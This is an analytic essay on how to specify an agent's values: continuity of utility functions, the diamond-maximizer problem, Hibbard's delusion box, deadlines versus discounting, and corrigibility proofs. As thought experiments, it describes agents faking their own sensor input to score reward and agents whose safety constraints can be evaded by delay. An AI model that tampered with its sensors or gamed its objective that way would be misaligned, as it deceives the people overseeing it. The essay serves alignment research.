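Infra-Bayesian physicalism does not yet determine whether an agent's values must be continuous. Kosoy and Appel present it for finite sets of programs and physical states and a fixed number of time steps, so every utility function in it is trivially computable. They point out that a form of discontinuity appears when the physical states are continuous. Suppose a program's output moves a needle by some distance. If the distance is greater than zero, however small, the needle's exact position reveals the output, so the universe certainly runs the program. If the distance is zero, the position reveals nothing and the universe may not run the program, so the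 lower bound on the probability that it does drops from 1 to 0.

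## What do these limits mean for specifying an agent's values?

Anyone who specifies an agent's values has to decide separately whether those values must be continuous and whether they may depend on things the agent does not observe. For example, a utility function that depends only on whether a vault contains a diamond today is continuous, because later events cannot affect it. But an agent that sees the vault only through a camera may never learn whether the stone is a diamond or glass.

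### Diamonds and pictures of diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamonds because they seem easy to define. In the problem, published on the website Arbital, a carbon atom counts as diamond when it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

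An agent like AIXI can maximise only functions of its percepts. Suppose we give it a utility function that rewards webcam pictures of diamonds. A companion article, *ontology identification*, points out that the agent could then build a device that takes over the webcam and shows it such pictures. If mining a diamond takes a year and faking the picture takes a day, discounting makes the fake even more attractive.

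A utility function over states of the world would avoid this, but the agent then needs a model of the world in which it can find diamonds. One of AIXI's hypotheses may contain a detailed model of every atom, but there is no general rule for where to look for diamonds in an arbitrary program.

We could fix the form of the agent's models in advance. The article describes an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, in which carbon is a basic ingredient and diamonds are easy to count. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. Giving probability 0 to every universe made of quarks leads to the same choices as giving all such universes the same utility,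 so the agent behaves as if it did not care about real diamonds.

The definition on Arbital is also discontinuous if the universe never ends, because a single diamond that lasts forever has infinite utility. Discounting later times would fix this, but it would not help the agent find diamonds in its model. A discounted count of diamond pictures is continuous, but it still rewards fakes.

### Utility over a learned model

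De Blanc says that defining utility on sequences of percepts is perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers the model q that best explains its history h so far. It then averages utility over the possible sequences z of the model's hidden states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

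Hibbard tests this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its percepts with any others. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined the device, argue that agents that maximise observed rewards would use it. In one of Hibbard's examples, the world consists of three bits that follow a predictable cycle, except that one of them takes the wrong value with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent normally sees two of the bits and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third.

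The third bit always equals the previous value of a bit that the agent sees, so an agent that keeps watching is always right about the third bit. An agent that uses the box has to rely on its model, and errors accumulate. After 100 steps it is right only about 66 per cent of the time, and its accuracy eventually falls to 50 per cent. This gives the agent a reason not to use the box.

This works because the history includes the agent's actions. A true picture and a fake can produce the same percept, but the history records that the agent switched on the box. A utility function of percepts alone, as in de Blanc's framework, cannot use that information. If someone else fakes the webcam's picture and leaves no trace, Hibbard's agent is fooled too.

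Hibbard gives two examples and no general proof. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing more by observing. The designer also has to describe in advance what the agent should look for, such as "John Smith is healthy", and that description may match nothing in the model the agent learns. Hibbard's examples use dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that influence each other over time. *Ontology identification* considers the same kind of model, because a designer can then refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond". But it warns that the best network might work by simulating some other program, which would hide the diamonds again.

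Hibbard shows that the score u(h) is computable if the procedures for learning the model and matching the description always halt. His agent adds up these scores, each between 0 and 1, with discount weights that have a finite sum. The total is therefore a continuous function of the complete history, so continuity doesn't restrict what the scores can refer to.

### From the world back to histories

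Let W be any bounded quantity in the world, such as the amount of diamond in a vault. After each step, the agent has an expected value of W given its history so far. By Lévy's upward theorem, these estimates converge with probability 1 as the history grows, like the estimates for propositions in the previous section. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) characterises the cases in which the estimates converge to the truth and those in which a program can compute how fast they converge.

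The limit is the expected value of W given everything the agent will ever observe. It equals W only if the observations determine W. But, as before, the limits define a utility function on almost all histories. This function has the same expected values as W, so it ranks policies the same way.

That function can be discontinuous even when W does not depend on the distant future. Suppose the stone in the vault is equally likely to be a diamond or a glass copy, and W is 1 for a diamond and 0 for glass. A daily test reports "diamond" with probability 0.6 if the stone is real and 0.4 if it is glass. Each "diamond" report multiplies the odds of a diamond by 1.5, and each "glass" report divides them by 1.5. If the stone is real, 100 days of testing will produce roughly 60 "diamond" reports and 40 "glass" reports, which puts the odds at 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1.

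The share of "diamond" reports tends to 0.6 or 0.4, and the agent's estimate tends to 1 or 0. But any finite sequence of reports can continue toward either limit, so the utility function over histories is discontinuous everywhere. W itself depends on one fact that was settled before the first test.

A utility function can also be discontinuous in the world's history while its expected value is continuous in the agent's observations. Suppose a lamp that the agent can neither see nor influence has probability 0.3 of ever lighting. A utility function that is 1 if the lamp ever lights and 0 otherwise is discontinuous in the world's history, but its expected value is 0.3 whatever the agent observes, and a constant function is continuous.

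The discontinuity in the vault example does not prevent a best policy from existing. If the world has finitely many possible states at each step and W is a continuous function of the world's history, two policies that agree for long enough have almost the same expected W, so the earlier argument shows that a best policy exists. A designer who wants this guarantee can therefore require continuity over histories of the world. Requiring continuity over observations instead would prevent the agent from caring whether the stone in the vault is real.

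### How close can a continuous substitute come?

Every continuous function differs from the button goal by at least 1/2 on some history. A designer who approximates the goal with a continuous function, much as researchers use discounted approximations of temporal goals to train agents, therefore cannot get closer than this on all histories.

To prove this, let g be continuous. The button goal is 0 on 0000…, so if g is at least 1/2 there, its error is at least 1/2. If g is below 1/2 there, continuity keeps it below 1/2 on every history whose first press comes late enough. The button goal is 1 on those histories, so g's error is more than 1/2. For the version in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, with utilities of 10 and −10, the same argument gives an error of at least 10.

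The constant function 1/2 achieves this bound, since it is wrong by exactly 1/2 everywhere, but it gives an agent no reason to do anything. "Press by day N" is wrong by 1 on histories where the first press comes after day N, yet an agent with that goal does press. The largest error is therefore a poor guide to how well a substitute utility function works.

The average error looks more promising. For any fixed probability distribution over histories, the expected error of "press by day N" is the probability that the first press comes after day N, which falls to zero as N grows. For the policy in the first section that waits forever with probability 1/2, the expected error is 1/(2N + 2), so a deadline of day 49 reduces it to 0.01. For an agent that tosses a fair coin every day, a deadline of day 7 is enough.

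But no deadline N works for every policy, because the error is 1 for an agent that always presses on day N + 1. This matters when the agent can respond to incentives. Suppose a designer observes the first policy and uses "press by day 49" to estimate how often the agent achieves the button goal. If waiting then starts to bring a small benefit, an agent that still has the original goal can wait until day 50 or later to press without losing any utility. The estimate was off by 0.01 before, but now it is 0 when the true value is 1.

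### Three ways to specify "press the button"

The designer could instead make the deadline part of the agent's own goal. To compare this with discounting and with the original goal, suppose that waiting until day t to press for the first time adds 0.1 × (1 − 1/t), and never pressing adds 0.1.

With a deadline of day 30, the agent waits until day 30 to press, for a total of 1.097. With a discount of 0.99 per day, pressing is worth 1 on day 1, 1.04 on day 2, 1.047 on day 3 and 1.045 on day 4, so the agent presses on day 3. With the original goal, pressing on day t gives a total of 1.1 − 0.1/t, which increases with t, so there is no best policy. An agent that postpones the press whenever waiting would increase its total never presses and gets 0.1.

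Deadlines and discounts prevent endless delay, but they also make the agent give up. Suppose a fault keeps it away from the button until day 1,000. Under the deadline, pressing is worth nothing by then. Under the discount, pressing is worth about 0.00004, while waiting for ever brings another 0.0001. From day 908 onwards, the discounting agent prefers never to press. An agent with the original goal could still gain a full unit of utility by pressing.

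A real risk can have the same effect as an artificial discount. Suppose the button breaks permanently with probability 0.01 each night, the agent cannot tell whether it works until it tries to press it, and the waiting bonus ends with the first attempt. Under the original goal, an attempt on day t is then worth 0.99^(t−1) + 0.1 × (1 − 1/t), exactly as with the discount, and the agent tries on day 3. But if the agent is kept away from the button until day 1,000 and then learns that it still works, it presses at once. If a designer's only worry is that the opportunity may disappear, it is better to give the agent accurate beliefs about that risk than to discount the goal.

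### Achievement and avoidance

The results reverse for goals of permanent avoidance. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if it never smashes a vase, and gains 0.1/t if it smashes the vase on day t. We can weaken the prohibition in the same two ways, by ending it after day 30 or by letting the loss from a smash on day t shrink to 0.99^(t−1).

| Specification | "Press on some day", when waiting pays | "Never smash the vase", when smashing pays |
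|---|---|---|
| Deadline of day 30 | Presses on day 30 | Smashes it on day 31 |
| Discount of 0.99 per day | Presses on day 3 | Smashes it on day 1,180 |
| No deadline or discount | Has no best policy | Never smashes it |

The reason is that a press by day 30 is enough to achieve "press on some day", whereas 30 days without a smash are not enough to achieve "never smash the vase". A deadline makes an achievement harder and a prohibition easier. (The discounting agent waits until day 1,180 because smashing only becomes profitable on day 908, and the net gain is then still growing.)

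Requiring all values to satisfy a single rule, such as continuity, therefore works better for achievements than for prohibitions. A designer can instead give each achievement a deadline or discount and leave the prohibitions permanent. The sum of these utilities is upper semicontinuous, so a best policy still exists.

### The same asymmetry in recent work

This asymmetry appears in recent work on AI systems as the distinction between safety and liveness. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. If they can drown, a constraint against letting them drown gives the robot a deadline for rescuing them. In another version, they cannot climb out but never drown. No finite delay then violates the duty to rescue them, so safety constraints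 alone cannot enforce it. A filter that blocks forbidden actions would always let the robot deliver another package before rescuing anyone.

A deadline would make the duty enforceable, but a rescue on the first day would then count the same as one on the last, even though the person in the water would prefer the earlier rescue. If each day of waiting is itself bad, the robot's values should include a penalty for delay anyway, which would also give it a reason to hurry.

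*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) requires that every user prompt eventually receive a final response. No log of a running system can show that this rule was broken, however long the user has waited, so an operator who wants to detect failures needs a time limit. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) avoids this problem by using a temporal logic for finite histories. It trains agents to reach a goal without stepping on bombs, and whether an agent succeeded can be determined by the end of each history.

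Prohibitions have the opposite weakness, because an agent can often satisfy them by doing nothing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that AI safety defines what is prohibited but not what excellence looks like. This problem concerns the content of the values, so choosing between continuous and discontinuous utility functions would not solve it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent has separate utilities for deferring to humans, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, and these outweigh a bounded reward for its task. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

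For a fixed number of steps H, he claims that a randomised program can check this efficiently. But a certificate for H steps still allows a violation at step H + 1, like the prohibition that ends after day 30. His definition also requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, which sampled runs cannot establish. A violation with a one-in-a-billion probability would almost certainly not appear in a million runs.

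His guarantee for agents that act repeatedly covers only those that value a reward less than a tenth as much if it comes one step later. The weights must be far enough apart that no stream of later rewards can compensate for a violation now. His conditions imply that every safety margin exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor, and that this sum exceeds 4.5α₄, where α₄ is the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. The smallest margin is less than α₄, so α₄ must be greater than 9α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/10.
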